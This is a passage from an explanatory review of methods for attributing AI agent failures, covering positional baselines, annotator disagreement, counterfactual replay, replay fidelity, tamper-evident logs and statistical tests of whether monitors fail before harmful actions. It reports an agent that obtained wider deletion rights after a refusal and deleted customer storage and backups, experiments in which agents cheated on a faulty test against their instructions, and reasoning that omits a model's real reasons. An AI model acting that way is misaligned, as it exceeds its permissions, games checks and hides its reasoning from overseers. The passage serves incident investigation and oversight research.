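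Even a trace with full inputs can leave out the component at fault. *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?* (2026) examined failures in which software between an agent's model and its tools may have changed a command. A second language model, given the whole trace, attributed 97 of 102 failures to the agent's model. The trace did not show what each piece of intermediate software had received, so an altered command could look like a mistake by the agent's model.

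### Always naming the last step

On some benchmarks, a rule that always names the last step as the decisive one does better than methods that analyse the run. Naagarajan and Streif (2026) tested this rule in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*. On three sets of runs it was right 67%, 88% and 96% of the time, ahead of every learned method they tried.

The three sets come from τ-bench, a test in which an agent serves a simulated customer of an airline or a shop. The agent succeeds if the company's database ends up in the right state, whatever it has told the customer. Naagarajan and Streif could therefore look for the decisive step by replay:

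1. Apply the correct actions for the task to a fresh copy of the database, which gives the target state.
2. After each change that the agent made to the database, check whether the correct actions could still reach the target.
3. Label the first change after which they could not.

Most failed runs have no decisive step. Of 596 failures by the small model Llama 3.1 8B, only 66 (11.1%) had one that replay could verify. The share was 36.4% in the airline tasks and 2.3% in the shop tasks. The remaining failures were omissions, in which the agent stopped while the goal was still within reach.

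Suppose a customer wants to exchange a pair of shoes. The agent looks up the order, checks the stock, apologises and transfers the customer to a human colleague. It has changed nothing in the database, so the exchange would still have worked after any of these steps, and replaying the run reveals no decisive step.

If the transfer is decisive because it ended the run and made failure inevitable, then the final step is decisive in every omission, whatever happened before it. That answer would be true, but it wouldn't help a developer understand why the agent gave up.

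A benchmark that labels one step per run must still choose a step when the agent failed by omitting something. Naagarajan and Streif chose the point where the agent gave up, which was either the transfer to a human or the last use of a tool. This is usually at the end of the run, where the last-step rule matches it. When they scored only the failures with a verified decisive step, the labelled steps were closer to the middle of the run and the rule did little better than guessing.

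The choice of convention also affected how accurate a language model appeared to be. Mistral Small 24B found the labelled step in 41% of one set of airline runs and 5% of another. When the researchers told it that the decisive step in a failure by omission was the one where the agent gave up, its accuracy rose to 85% and 31%. Using a different definition had caused most of its apparent errors in the first set and about a quarter of those in the second.

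Naagarajan and Streif recommend reporting how far a method beats the best rule that ignores content:

*L* = accuracy of the method − accuracy of the best positional rule.

Each positional rule selects the same position in every run, either the first, middle or last step. A method with 53% accuracy has *L* = −35 percentage points if the best positional rule scores 88%, and +37 points if the best one scores 16%. The table shows the results for several sets of runs.

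| Runs | Best positional rule | Method tested by Naagarajan and Streif | Best published method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, shop | Last step, 96% | 12% | – |
| Llama 8B, airline | Last step, 88% | 53% | – |
| Llama 70B, airline | Last step, 67% | 31% | – |
| Qwen 7B, airline | Last step, 15% | 32% | – |
| Who&When, software-assembled | First step, 16% | 30% | 52% |
| Who&When, human-designed | Last step, 12% | 17% | 28% |

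The last-step rule does so well on the Llama runs because omissions are common there. On the Qwen runs, where the agent more often made a harmful change, the rule's score drops to 15%. On Who&When, the best published methods and the newer models that Zheng and colleagues tested clearly beat the positional rules. The original study's best result on the human-designed runs was 8.8%, lower than the last-step rule would have scored.

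How often a failure has a verified decisive step depends on the agent and the task. On airline tasks, the share ranged from 0 of 30 failures by Mistral 24B to about a third of failures by Llama 8B. On customer-service tasks for a telecoms company, it was 87.4% of 199 failures by GPT-4.1. A general claim about where agents usually go wrong may therefore reflect the choice of test.

The replay method can place the point of no return too early because it only checks whether one list of correct actions can still reach the target. An agent might have recovered by another route, such as first reversing its own mistake. The method also needs a goal that software can check, which many real tasks lack.

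### Disagreement over a single label

*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) argues that asking for one decisive step is often a badly posed question. A step is an error only by comparison with a correct way of doing the task, and many tasks have several correct ways. In one example, agents could answer a question by searching the web or by writing code. An analyst who expects a search will blame the step where the agents start coding, while an analyst who accepts code will look for a later mistake. A benchmark with a single label then marks one of these reasonable answers wrong.

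To measure the disagreement, In and colleagues hired three annotators with at least five years' experience in AI. Each read the same 289 runs and marked every step they thought had led to failure, giving a reason and a better action. They received no guidance on which strategy to treat as correct. Of the steps marked by at least one annotator, 56.1% were marked by only one, 27.8% by two and 16.2% by all three.

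The three annotators disagreed a lot, but not all of their disagreement was about which step was decisive. They could mark as many steps as they liked, so a strict annotator would mark small mistakes that a lenient one let pass, even if both agreed on the worst one. Some marks may also have been errors. The disagreement shows that the decisive step is hard to identify from the trace, but it doesn't show that each annotator is right.

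Annotators seem to disagree less when asked the narrower question of which single step was decisive. Chen and colleagues measured agreement before any discussion for TraceElephant, which uses similar systems and many of the same kinds of task. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step. These figures can't be compared directly with those for the 289 runs, which used a different measure. Much disagreement remains, as it does when accident analysts draw causal links.

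In and colleagues propose ranking steps by how many annotators marked them, so that developers start with the steps everyone considers a problem. They asked each language model for its answer three times, combined the answers into a ranking, and compared it with the human ranking. On a scale from 0 to 1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.44 on runs from human-designed systems, against 0.13 for random rankings. On runs from software-assembled systems, it scored 0.79, against 0.31 for random rankings.

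They conclude that earlier benchmarks made models look worse than they are. The scores partly support this, since a ranking gives credit for reasonable answers that a single label would reject. However, ranking is an easier test, and they compared the models' rankings with random ones. Naagarajan and Streif's results suggest that a ranking based only on position would have been harder to beat.

Other data also suggest that one label per run can be too few or too many. According to Naagarajan and Streif, 81.1% of the 143 traces in the TRAIL benchmark contain more than one labelled error, and the average is about four per trace. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) started with 100 failed runs and excluded 12 because the agent's behaviour had not caused the failure. In the other 88, its annotators labelled the steps that contributed to the failure, without assuming there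 was only one.

### Inserting a known error

Another way to avoid disputes over labels is to create the failure deliberately. Liu, Xi and colleagues did this in *Who&When Pro* (2026). They replayed successful runs exactly up to a chosen step, inserted an error there and let the run continue. This produced 12,326 failed runs involving text, images or video. The description published with the data, *whowhen pro*, lists 17 kinds of error, including invented facts, wrong settings for a tool and stopping too early.

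This answers much of the objection from In and colleagues. Nobody has to decide which strategy was correct, because the original run had already succeeded with the one it used. The makers know where the error is because they put it there. The label still depends on the replay being accurate and on the agent making no new mistake later in the run. Pakhomov and Nijkamp note that Who&When Pro does not report how closely its replays matched the original runs.

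The method tests whether a model can find an error with a known position. It cannot show that natural failures have one decisive step, and its results apply to natural failures only if the inserted errors resemble natural ones. According to the dataset's description, the inserted errors are realistic. Scores on different benchmarks provide an indirect check of that resemblance. Jin and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Luna go through runs from three benchmarks step by step, without training it on any of them.

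| Runs | Source of the error | Random guessing | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When Pro, text | Inserted | 25.7% | 63.6% |
| Who&When, software-assembled | Natural | 16.4% | 32.0% |
| Who&When, human-designed | Natural | 5.8% | 19.0% |
| TraceElephant, Captain-Agent | Natural | 12.6% | 29.4% |
| TraceElephant, Magentic-One | Natural | 5.9% | 15.9% |

Luna found inserted errors about two to four times as often as natural ones. But random guessing also does better on the inserted errors in Who&When Pro, because its runs offer fewer steps to choose from. Luna was 2.5 times as accurate as guessing on inserted errors and between 2.0 and 3.3 times as accurate on natural ones, so the inserted errors look no easier by that measure. This comparison may obscure a real difference, though, because even a perfect score on Who&When Pro would be only about four times as good as guessing.

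Disputed labels could also explain part of the gap. If experts would accept either of two steps in a natural failure, a model that picks the unlabelled one loses the point. Inserted errors do not have this problem, so a model could score higher on them even if they were as hard to notice as natural ones.

Inserted errors seem easier to recognise, at least for a system trained on them. Jin and colleagues' method, ReCast, found 91.4% of the errors in Who&When Pro after training on other runs from that benchmark. After training on a separate collection, it found between 27.0% and 45.4% of the errors in the table's natural failures. ReCast may have learned to recognise inserted errors from clues such as wording that differs slightly from the agent's own, but training and testing on similar runs would raise the score even without such clues. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) left out Who&When Pro's single-agent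 runs because attribution on them was "nearly saturated", and used 1,750 multi-agent runs instead.

A fairer comparison would start with natural failures in which replay has verified the decisive step. Researchers could insert errors into successful runs by the same agent on the same tasks, match the two groups for length and error position, and give both to a model that had trained on neither. If the model still found the inserted errors more often, high scores on Who&When Pro would overstate how well it can explain real failures. The comparison would still leave out omissions, which made up nearly nine in ten of the Llama failures that Naagarajan and Streif replayed.

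## Testing a claimed sequence by replaying the run

A label on a failed run records what somebody believes went wrong, and counterfactual replay can test that belief. Suppose an investigator claims that a run failed because the agent refunded the wrong amount at step 40. The test has five steps:

1. Restore the run to its state just before step 40, including the files, the databases and everything the agent had read so far.
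2. Replace the agent's action with another one, such as a refund of the right amount.
3. Let the same agent continue on its own, and check whether it completes the task.
4. Repeat this several times, because the agent may act differently each time.
5. Do the same again with the agent's original action. This is the placebo.

The placebo is necessary because a second attempt often ends differently even when nothing has been changed. Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Repair or Resample?*, reran 54 successful runs three times each under the same settings, and 85 of the 162 reruns failed. A failed run can also succeed on a rerun by chance. In one of their examples, an agent had to find how often it snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve between 2014 and 2023. It failed because the web pages it had extracted did not contain the weather records. On a rerun it gave the accepted answer, 30%, but said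 it had relied on general historical patterns. If a developer had changed the agent's instructions before that rerun, the change would have looked like a repair.

*CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) uses no placebo. It counts a step as responsible if at least one of three replacement actions turns failure into success. But if an agent has a 20% chance of recovering on any new attempt, at least one of three attempts will succeed 49% of the time (1 − 0.8³), even if the replacements do nothing. In three of its four sets of tasks, *CausalFlow* also predicts the result of each replacement instead of running it, so a wrong prediction could make a harmless step look responsible.

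### ReplayRCA

Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, turned replay with a placebo into a benchmark. A model reads a failed run, knowing that it failed but not why, and names one step and one replacement action. Its score is

causal repair = success rate with the new action − success rate with the original action.

If the agent succeeds in 4 of 5 continuations with the new action and in 1 of 5 with the original, the score is 80% − 20% = 60 percentage points.

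These figures come from a run in which an agent at a simulated online shop had to compensate a customer for late deliveries. Thirteen models diagnosed the run, which took 44 steps and failed because the final email was missing or incomplete.

| Replacement action | Models | Success with new action | Success with original action | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 43: send a different email | 7 | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | +80 |
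| Step 43: send a different email | 2 | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 | +60 |
| Step 34: look up a certain order | 2 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 | +60 |
| Step 34: look up another order | 1 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 | +20 |
| Step 42: refund €12.26 instead of €2.66 | 1 | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 | −60 |

Five continuations with each action are too few to settle a single case. If the new action made no difference and five of the ten continuations succeeded, the successes would still split 4–1 or more unevenly about one time in five. With ten continuations for each action, the successes would split 8–2 or more unevenly by chance only about 2% of the time.

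Across 62 failures, Grok 4.7 scored highest of the 13 models, with 51.3 points (95% confidence interval 40 to 63). None of the 78 pairs of models differed significantly after correcting for multiple comparisons, so the benchmark does not establish which model is best. It does show that a single well-chosen action can often rescue a failed run. Five of the failures were not repaired by any model.

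GPT-6.1 Sol scored 45.2 points when it could choose any step and 28.1 when it had to choose the last one. Always choosing the last step, which did so well on some labelled benchmarks, is therefore a poor rule here, but the last step is sometimes the right choice. In the 117 diagnoses where models chose it freely, the agent succeeded 90% of the time with the new action and never with the original. These runs were typically missing one action at the end.

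Agreement between models also poorly predicted whether their repairs worked. GPT-6 Astra chose the most popular step more often than any other model but ranked eighth in causal repair.

The scores apply to persistent failures. Canale and Soulis kept a failed run only if the agent had also failed at least two of three fresh attempts at the task and recovered in at most one of five placebo replays. When they looked for such failures in a stronger agent, 210 attempts produced only three candidates, and the agent recovered in at least 60% of the replays of each. Testing intermittent failures, which may be more typical of capable agents, would require many more continuations.

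### When two steps cause a failure together

Replacing one action at a time can mislead when a failure needs two mistakes. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) addresses this by treating a run as a structural causal model, a set of variables with rules for how each depends on earlier ones. The agent's instructions and history determine how likely it is to take each action. The action produces a tool result, and both are added to the history for the next step.

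An investigator can change any of these variables, for example by forcing an action, replacing a tool's result or switching to another model. The simplest intervention is to resample a step, which means letting the same agent decide again from the same state. The investigator does not need to know the right action to do this.

Resampling a step also makes the agent redo every later step. If the real mistake was at step 8, resampling step 2 may make the run succeed only because the agent reaches step 8 again and chooses better. Shah therefore selects the latest step at which resampling still has a clear effect, and calls it the point of commitment. This rule favours late steps by design, so it cannot identify the earliest cause.

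Shah splits responsibility between steps using the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among its contributors. Suppose an agent deletes customer records only if it both picks the wrong folder and skips a check. In the failed run it did both. If the agent redoes either decision, it gets that decision wrong 30% of the time.

| Mistakes kept from the failed run | Chance of deletion |
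|---|---|
| Neither | 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% |
| Wrong folder only | 30% |
| Skipped check only | 30% |
| Both | 100% |

Holding the wrong folder fixed when replaying the failed run raises the risk by 21 points if the check is left open (from 9% to 30%) and by 70 points if the skipped check is also held fixed (from 30% to 100%). The folder's share is the average, 45.5 points. The skipped check has the same share, and together they account for the full 91-point rise. In an artificial test with the same probabilities, Shah's software recovered nearly these values, 44 and 45 points, and gave a third, irrelevant step about zero. Resampling one step at a time would have overcounted, because resampling the first mistake and everything after it lowers the risk by 91 points and resampling the second lowers it by 70, for a total of 161.

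The Shapley value divides responsibility between the two mistakes by averaging over both orders in which an analyst could add them. The shares would be the same whichever mistake the agent made first, so they give no evidence about order. Shah checked the method's accuracy only on artificial models whose answers were known in advance.

### What a successful replay proves

Canale and Soulis give the example of an agent that skips reading the refund policy at step 5 and issues the wrong refund at step 40. Making it read the policy at step 5 or correcting the amount at step 40 could make the run succeed. If an investigator corrects only step 40 and the run succeeds, they know that step 40 affects the outcome but not whether it was the earliest cause, because nobody has tested the 39 steps before it.

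If the replayed run succeeds after an action is replaced, that does not prove the original action was a mistake. The new action might give the agent a useful fact that it had no reason to look for at that point. If the run still fails, the original action could still have been a mistake, because another error may have been enough to make the run fail by itself.

Replay takes the order of steps from the trace, so it cannot recover the order of events that the trace leaves out. In the storage incident, no replay of the agent would show whether the backup failed before the deletion. Replay could still test whether the company's version is plausible. Investigators could restore the agent with its old permissions, let it misread the instruction, and see whether it asks for wider permissions. If it never asked in 50 attempts, the true rate of asking would probably be below 6%, and the company's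 account would look weak. If it often asked, that would show only that the agent could have made the request that Tuesday.

### Testing every step

To support the claim that step 12 was the earliest cause, an investigator would also have to test steps 1 to 11 and find that changing them makes no difference. The failed runs in ReplayRCA average 66 steps. With five continuations for a new action and five for the placebo at each step, testing every step of an average run would take 660 continuations, and testing all 62 runs would take about 41,000. The study used 6,258 continuations, including its pilots.

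Even that would cover only one replacement per step, and another might have worked. Testing 66 steps at the usual 5% significance level would also produce about three false alarms per run if no step mattered.

It takes less compute to continue the run from various points without replacing anything. Each set of continuations estimates the agent's chance of success from its starting point, as the placebo does. If the chance is 50% after step 11 and 5% after step 12, most of the damage happened at step 12. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, did this for 47 failed attempts by a coding agent to fix bugs in real software. They first ran eight continuations from each of several widely spaced points, then narrowed in on the largest drops and ran more continuations there. This took an average of 331 continuations per run, or 15,576 in total,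 including some that they used only to test other models' diagnoses.

In one run, the agent's success rate fell from 9 of 32 to 0 of 32 after a file search at step 6 turned its attention to the wrong part of the code. In 35 of the 47 runs, the largest drop came no later than the agent's first edit. This is evidence that these runs usually went wrong while the agent was still exploring, before it had changed any code.

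The evidence is weaker for exact steps. When Shen and colleagues simulated their procedure on the measured curves, it recovered the correct step 28% of the time and came within three steps 47% of the time. In 30 of the 47 runs, the chance of success fell gradually, and no single step accounted for half of the loss. A claim that the decisive step came one or two steps before the first edit would therefore need many more continuations.

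Part of a drop may also come from the test itself. The agent had 100 steps for each task, so a continuation from step 80 had only 20 left. Shen and colleagues repeated the first stage on ten runs and gave every continuation the full 100 steps. The largest drop stayed within three steps of its original location in only six of the ten runs.

This approach would also miss a habitual mistake. If an agent always skips the refund policy, its chance of success is already low before that step and does not fall there. Replacing the action could still reveal the problem, so an investigator looking for the earliest cause would need both tests. The continuations help decide which replacements to try, and they seem to be a better guide than reading the trace. When four models read the 47 failed runs, only seven of their 188 answers named the step with the largest drop.

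### Whether the restored run matches the original

A replay result is only as reliable as the restoration it starts from. In ReplayRCA, the shop always responds the same way to the same actions, which few real systems do, and the software checks that every earlier result matches the recording exactly.

In *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, Liu and Lu (2026) tested whether replaying an agent's run reproduces the original. They used AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps for email, payments and music, and reran the agent's recorded code from 71 failed runs without calling a model. A replay passed only if it twice reproduced all the printed output, all the database changes and the final verdict. Under the declared settings, 42 of the 71 runs passed. When Liu and Lu reset the random-number generator before every interaction, 68 passed.

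Most of this gap came from printed text, such as different expiry times for login tokens (the temporary keys that identify a user). When Liu and Lu compared only the databases and verdicts, the gap shrank from 26 runs to four. This looser check is enough to show how the recorded actions changed the database, but it may not be enough for counterfactual replay, because a live agent can react to changes in the text it reads.

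Dropping the runs that fail the strict check could bias a study. Under the declared settings, all 41 runs with at most one login request passed, but only one of the 30 runs with two or more did. Those 30 included every run that used several apps, so the remaining sample would be almost entirely simpler work. Shen and colleagues also had to leave out about a quarter of the runs they tried to replay.

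Even a run that passes may have hidden state, which is information that affects later steps but isn't covered by the checks. Liu and Lu restored one run in two ways, and both versions passed. The agent's current login token was identical to an earlier token in the first version but not in the second. When the agent logged out, the first version began rejecting requests that used the earlier token, while the second still accepted them. An investigator replacing an action at that point could have got either result.

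The position in a sequence of random numbers can also be hidden state. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a test environment in which tools failed at random. At a failure rate of 5%, runs from nine of the 24 restored states diverged from the originals, and at 20%, runs from 20 of them did. Five restored copies of each state always agreed with each other, so comparing copies would not have exposed the error. Saving the position in the random sequence removed every difference.

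The agent's own model adds more variation. Pakhomov and Nijkamp got the same output from all 34 calls they repeated on a system they controlled, but from none of the four they repeated on a model hosted by another company. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that the probabilities a model assigns to possible next words vary between identical runs, negligibly for probabilities near 0 or 1 but significantly for those between 0.2 and 0.8. A replay is therefore likely to be least stable at steps where the agent could easily have acted differently, and the disputed step may be one of them. Repeating the continuations and comparing success rates deals with this kind of randomness.

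Repeating a replay does not help if the model has changed. Canale and Soulis note that researchers can keep a fixed copy of an open-weight model, whose files are public, but not of one they reach through a provider. Once the provider retires a version, a replay with its successor tests a different agent. Investigators can still run the recorded actions, as Liu and Lu did with code from a 2024 version of GPT-4o, but this cannot show how the old agent would have responded to a new action.

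Outside systems change as well. When Luan and colleagues replayed one run, Wikipedia rejected a request it had originally answered, because there had been too many requests. Their software avoids this problem up to the step under test by supplying recorded responses. After that step, the agent may make new requests that have no recorded response. Restoring the earlier steps this way reproduced the original failure in 81% of attempts, compared with 68% when the agent restarted from the beginning.

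Some actions, such as sending an email or a payment, are also unsafe to repeat. Investigators can use a simulated service instead, but the result then depends on how well the simulation imitates the real service. Adding a way to save and restore a system can take considerable engineering effort, as *DoVer* (2025), another study of replay, found with two existing agent systems.

### Setting the order in advance

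Researchers can set the order of events themselves instead of reconstructing it. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) did this in most of 17 experiments on whether AI agents learn to cheat from each other. The agents received programming problems in which one test expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. Their instructions forbade them to cheat by writing code just to pass that test, and told them to report any task they could not complete. They could also open a file of their teammates' earlier submissions.

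In one experiment, Vaid placed up to three cheats in this file before the agents began, each marked as accepted. With one cheat in the file, 86% of GPT-4.1 agents cheated, compared with 9% when there was none. For GPT-5.6 Terra, the figures were 58% and 17%. Because the groups had the same instructions and problems, and the teammate's cheat was there before any agent acted, the difference is strong evidence that seeing a cheat made these agents more likely to cheat. In a separate experiment, Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

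Vaid also reports a more striking but less secure result. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. This comparison appears to come from teams whose files contained live teammates' submissions, so a problem that was easy to cheat on could have led both the teammate and the agent to cheat. The planted cheats rule out this common cause.

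The same caution applies to Vaid's networks of 256 agents, where 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Vaid planted one cheater in each network, but most agents' exposure depended on what their live neighbours did. Some agents cheated before any neighbour had. In a follow-up experiment, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail the faulty test, while none cheated when the file was empty.

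The experiments also refute the claim that agents cheat only after seeing another agent do it. In teams that started with an empty file, 133 of 408 agents cheated in the first round. Vaid traced this largely to a sentence telling agents that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Among agents working alone with an empty file, 30 of 68 cheated after reading that sentence. Without the sentence, 4 of 68 agents cheated in teams with an empty file.

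Planting a cheat shows what can follow, but not how often that sequence occurs in ordinary use. To explain a particular incident, an investigator would still need a record showing that the agent opened the file before cheating.

Vaid also concludes, without testing it directly, that a warning works before the system accepts a cheat and largely fails afterwards. After an honest teammate posted a warning, 20% of agents cheated if the file left the cheat unmarked, but 82% did if it marked the cheat as accepted. The experiment varied whether the cheat was marked as accepted, not whether the warning came before or after the acceptance. To test the timing, Vaid would have to give two groups the same warning and the same notice of acceptance, in opposite orders.

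## Logs that would make claims about order testable

An experimenter can decide which event comes first, but investigators of a real incident depend on whatever the systems recorded. Those records can test a claim about order only if they could have contradicted it. An ordering hypothesis is a claim that one kind of failure precedes another, stated so that records could refute it.

The claim that the monitor fails before the agent's harmful action could mean three things, and different evidence would refute each. If it means that this happens in every incident, one well-documented case in which the monitor failed later, or kept working throughout, refutes it. If it means most incidents that include both a monitor failure and a harmful action, refuting it requires a count of those incidents. If it means that a failed monitor is a warning of harm, it would be wrong if monitors were down just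 as often when agents took similar actions without causing harm.

To test the claim about most incidents by counting, analysts need exact definitions of "fails" and "harmful action", because an author could give the same failure up to four different times. They could sensibly date the monitor's failure from the moment it could no longer have raised an alert, since a monitor with a dormant bug still works. They could date the harmful action from the moment a tool starts to carry out the command, since a refused command does no damage. Analysts should write these definitions down before they look at the incidents. Otherwise they could date the monitor's failure from a faulty update three weeks earlier whenever that suited the hypothesis, and almost every incident would fit.

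A program that crashes may write nothing in its log, so the only sign of the crash is often that the next signal is missing. In the storage incident, the monitor sent a signal every hour, so the time it stopped is known only to within an hour, and both the misreading and the deletion happened in that hour. A signal every ten seconds would narrow the window to about ten seconds and use almost no resources.

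### The records needed

Ezell and colleagues listed the records that would help investigators find the causes of an agent incident. Their list covers much of what investigators need to establish the order of failures, although that was not its main purpose.

| Record | What it helps to establish | In the list by Ezell and colleagues? |
|---|---|---|
| Event definitions fixed in advance | Which moment counts as the failure | No |
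| Clock times with stated uncertainty | The order of events on different machines | Time stamps, without uncertainty |
| Identifiers linking each message and tool call to its origin | The order when clocks are too imprecise | User, session and component identifiers |
| Model and prompt versions | Whether two runs are comparable | Yes |
| Random seeds | Part of what a faithful replay needs | Yes |
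| Tool state before and after each call | Whether something else changed the tool in between | Yes |
| Change logs | When a dormant fault entered the system | Yes, for each model version |
| Tamper-evident storage outside the agent's reach | Whether anyone altered the record later | No |
| Comparable harmless runs | Whether the order is a warning sign | Only while ordinary logs last |

Ezell and colleagues also recommend that developers record how an agent gained access to each tool, for example with a user's credentials or through an account it created. In the storage dispute, this record could show who asked for the wider permissions.

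Clock synchronisation software already estimates how far a machine's clock may be off, so a system could copy that estimate into its log. When the clocks are too inaccurate to show the order of events, an investigator can still follow the chain of calls from one machine to another if every tool call has its own number and the tool repeats that number in its reply. Matching messages by their content would often work too, but it fails when an agent sends the same request twice.

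An agent that can delete customer records may also be able to delete logs. The agent in the PocketOS incident deleted the backups along with the database. People may also have reasons to change a log, especially if they expect a lawsuit. One protection is to give each entry a fingerprint, a short code computed from its contents that changes if anyone alters a single character. Each entry also contains the previous entry's fingerprint, so changing an old entry breaks the chain from that point on. Someone who controls the whole log could recompute every later fingerprint, so the system should send its latest fingerprint to an outside party every few minutes. These measures cannot reveal an entry that was false from the start or an event that the system never logged.

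Fingerprints can also help establish order. If the monitor's log contains the fingerprint of the storage service's entry 812, the storage service wrote that entry before the monitor logged the fingerprint, whatever either clock showed.

Harmless runs have no harmful action whose timing can be compared with the monitor's failure, so analysts need an equivalent moment, such as the first bulk deletion of any kind. A company could keep full records of a random 1% of its runs. For each incident, it could also keep several harmless runs by the same model version on the same kind of task in the same week. Ezell and colleagues propose keeping all logs for an initial period and extending it if an investigation needs more time. If a company extended the period only for incidents, the logs it kept past the initial period would cover only incidents, as the incident databases do.

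### One entry in the storage log

The permission system in the storage incident recorded only the day of the change, under a shared account. Suppose it had written this entry instead:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Event | Agent's deletion rights widened |
| Time | Tuesday 14:22:16.4, give or take 0.1 seconds |
| Recorded by | Permission service, version 3.8 |
| Requested by | Agent run 5521, step 9 |
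| Reason for request | Storage service refused the command at step 8 |
| Granted by | Automatic rule 12 |
| Rights before | Test data only |
| Rights after | All customer storage |
| Agent's model and prompt | Model version 7, prompt version 41 |
| Position in log | Entry 20,418, with the fingerprint of entry 20,417 |

In the agent's trace, step 8 is the first command aimed at the customer records, sent at 14:20. The misreading therefore happened before the refusal, the refusal before the request, and the request before the wider permissions. This order holds even if the clocks are wrong. The "rights before" field also shows that an administrator had not widened the permissions that morning and left them that way.

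The entry rules out every order in which the permissions changed before the misreading. That removes 20 of the 40 orders that fitted the old records, including the one in the supplier's report.

The remaining 20 orders differ in when the backup failed and when the monitor stopped. If the backup job had also logged its error, at 02:00, only four orders would be left. The company's order would be ruled out, because its report puts the backup failure last. Each report would then have one important pair of events the wrong way round. The company would need to restrict the automatic rule, as its own report implies, and to sound an alarm when a backup fails, as the supplier recommends.

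### Testing the hypothesis on 28 incidents

Suppose investigators collect 28 incidents in which a monitor failed and an agent did something harmful. The records settle the order in 20 of them, and the monitor failed first in 15 of those. A two-sided sign test asks how often a split at least this uneven, in either direction, would occur if both orders were equally likely:

*p* = 2 × [C(20,15) + C(20,16) + … + C(20,20)] / 2²⁰ = 2 × 21,700 / 1,048,576 ≈ 0.04.

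Here C(20,15) is the number of ways to choose 15 incidents out of 20. The result meets the usual 5% standard, but it is weak evidence that the monitor tends to fail first. The 95% confidence interval for the share runs from about 51% to 91%, and if investigators had put one of the 15 in the wrong order, correcting it would raise *p* to 0.12.

The eight unresolved incidents could change the result much more. If the monitor failed second in all of them, it failed first in 15 of 28 incidents, or 54%. If it failed first in all of them, the figure is 23 of 28, or 82%. At 54%, *p* is 0.85, and the apparent pattern disappears. With all eight resolved, *p* would stay below 0.05 only if the monitor had failed first in at least five of them.

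The unresolved incidents probably differ from the resolved ones. Many monitors also record what the agent does, so a monitor that fails first may leave the harmful action poorly documented. Such incidents would be more likely to remain unresolved, and 15 out of 20 would understate the true share in which the monitor failed first. However, investigators would also fail to order events that happened almost together, and in those incidents the split might be close to even.

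The test treats the incidents as independent. If one faulty update stopped the same supplier's monitor at six companies, those six incidents are closer to one observation than to six.

It also assumes that either order would be equally likely if the two events were unrelated. That depends on how far investigators look before and after the harmful action. Suppose they count any monitor failure from 24 hours before the action to one hour after it. A monitor that failed at a random moment in that period would fail before the action 96% of the time, so 15 out of 20 would be *fewer* than chance predicts. Using periods of equal length before and after the action would solve this if monitors fail at a steady rate. Investigators should also exclude monitors that staff switched off in response to the incident.

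Twenty incidents are enough to detect only a strong pattern. If the monitor really came first in 75% of cases, investigators would need about 30 incidents with a known order to have an 80% chance of a significant result. If the true share were 60%, they would need about 200.

### Whether written reasoning shows when an agent decided

Some hypotheses about order concern decisions, for example that agents decide to get around a restriction before they look for a permitted way to finish the task. Several experiments suggest that a choice can exist before the agent states it in its written reasoning. If the trace contains that reasoning, a reader who dates the decision from the statement may therefore place it too late.

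Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, used a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, to predict whether the model would call a tool. The probe was highly reliable, in some cases before the model had written any reasoning. They then altered the activations along the direction the probe had found, which reversed the model's choice in between 7% and 79% of examples, depending on the model and the test. When the choice changed, the written reasoning often justified the new one. Someone who read only the text would see an argument leading to a decision, with no sign of the intervention.

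*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) reports a similar result for answers to questions. A probe could predict the final answer from the activations before the reasoning began, and changing the activations along the probe's direction shifted the answer far more than equally large changes in unrelated directions did.

However, a probe's success does not by itself show when a decision was made. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) distinguishes the model's final answer from the candidate it is about to write down, and shows why researchers should test for both at the same point in the text. If an agent is about to consider folder B and then reject it, a probe might detect "folder B" at that moment, and a researcher could mistake this for a decision to delete the folder. This objection is strongest against dating a decision from the first moment a probe can read it,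 and weaker against the experiments that changed the choice by changing the activations.

A model can also keep writing reasoning steps after they have stopped affecting its answer. Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, corrupted individual steps and measured how far the model's confidence in its answer fell. Steps in roughly the last 15–30% of the text had little effect or a negative one. The tasks involved syntax, logic and arithmetic, so the figure may not apply to an agent that keeps receiving new information from its tools.

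Written reasoning can also leave out the real reason for a choice. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews experiments published in 2023 and 2025 in which models often followed a hint in the question without mentioning it. It also cites 2025 work by Emmons and colleagues, who found that written reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to do the task. The text may therefore be a better guide to how an agent worked through a long calculation than to why it made a simple yes-or-no choice.

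Investigators can often avoid the problem by using events that the system does record. An agent cannot misread an instruction before receiving it, and the misreading must come before the first command based on it. Suppose the storage agent received its instruction at 14:19:50 and sent that command at 14:20:05. The misreading occurred within those 15 seconds, regardless of the written reasoning, and more than two minutes before the permissions changed.

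Some hypotheses depend on the order of events within those 15 seconds, such as whether the agent recognised a risk before choosing to ignore it. Investigators cannot determine this from the text. They could restart the agent many times from the moment it received the instruction. If 49 of 50 attempts led to the same command, what the agent had already read largely determined the choice. This would show how predictable the choice was, but the choice might still not have happened at an exact moment.

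### What current rules require

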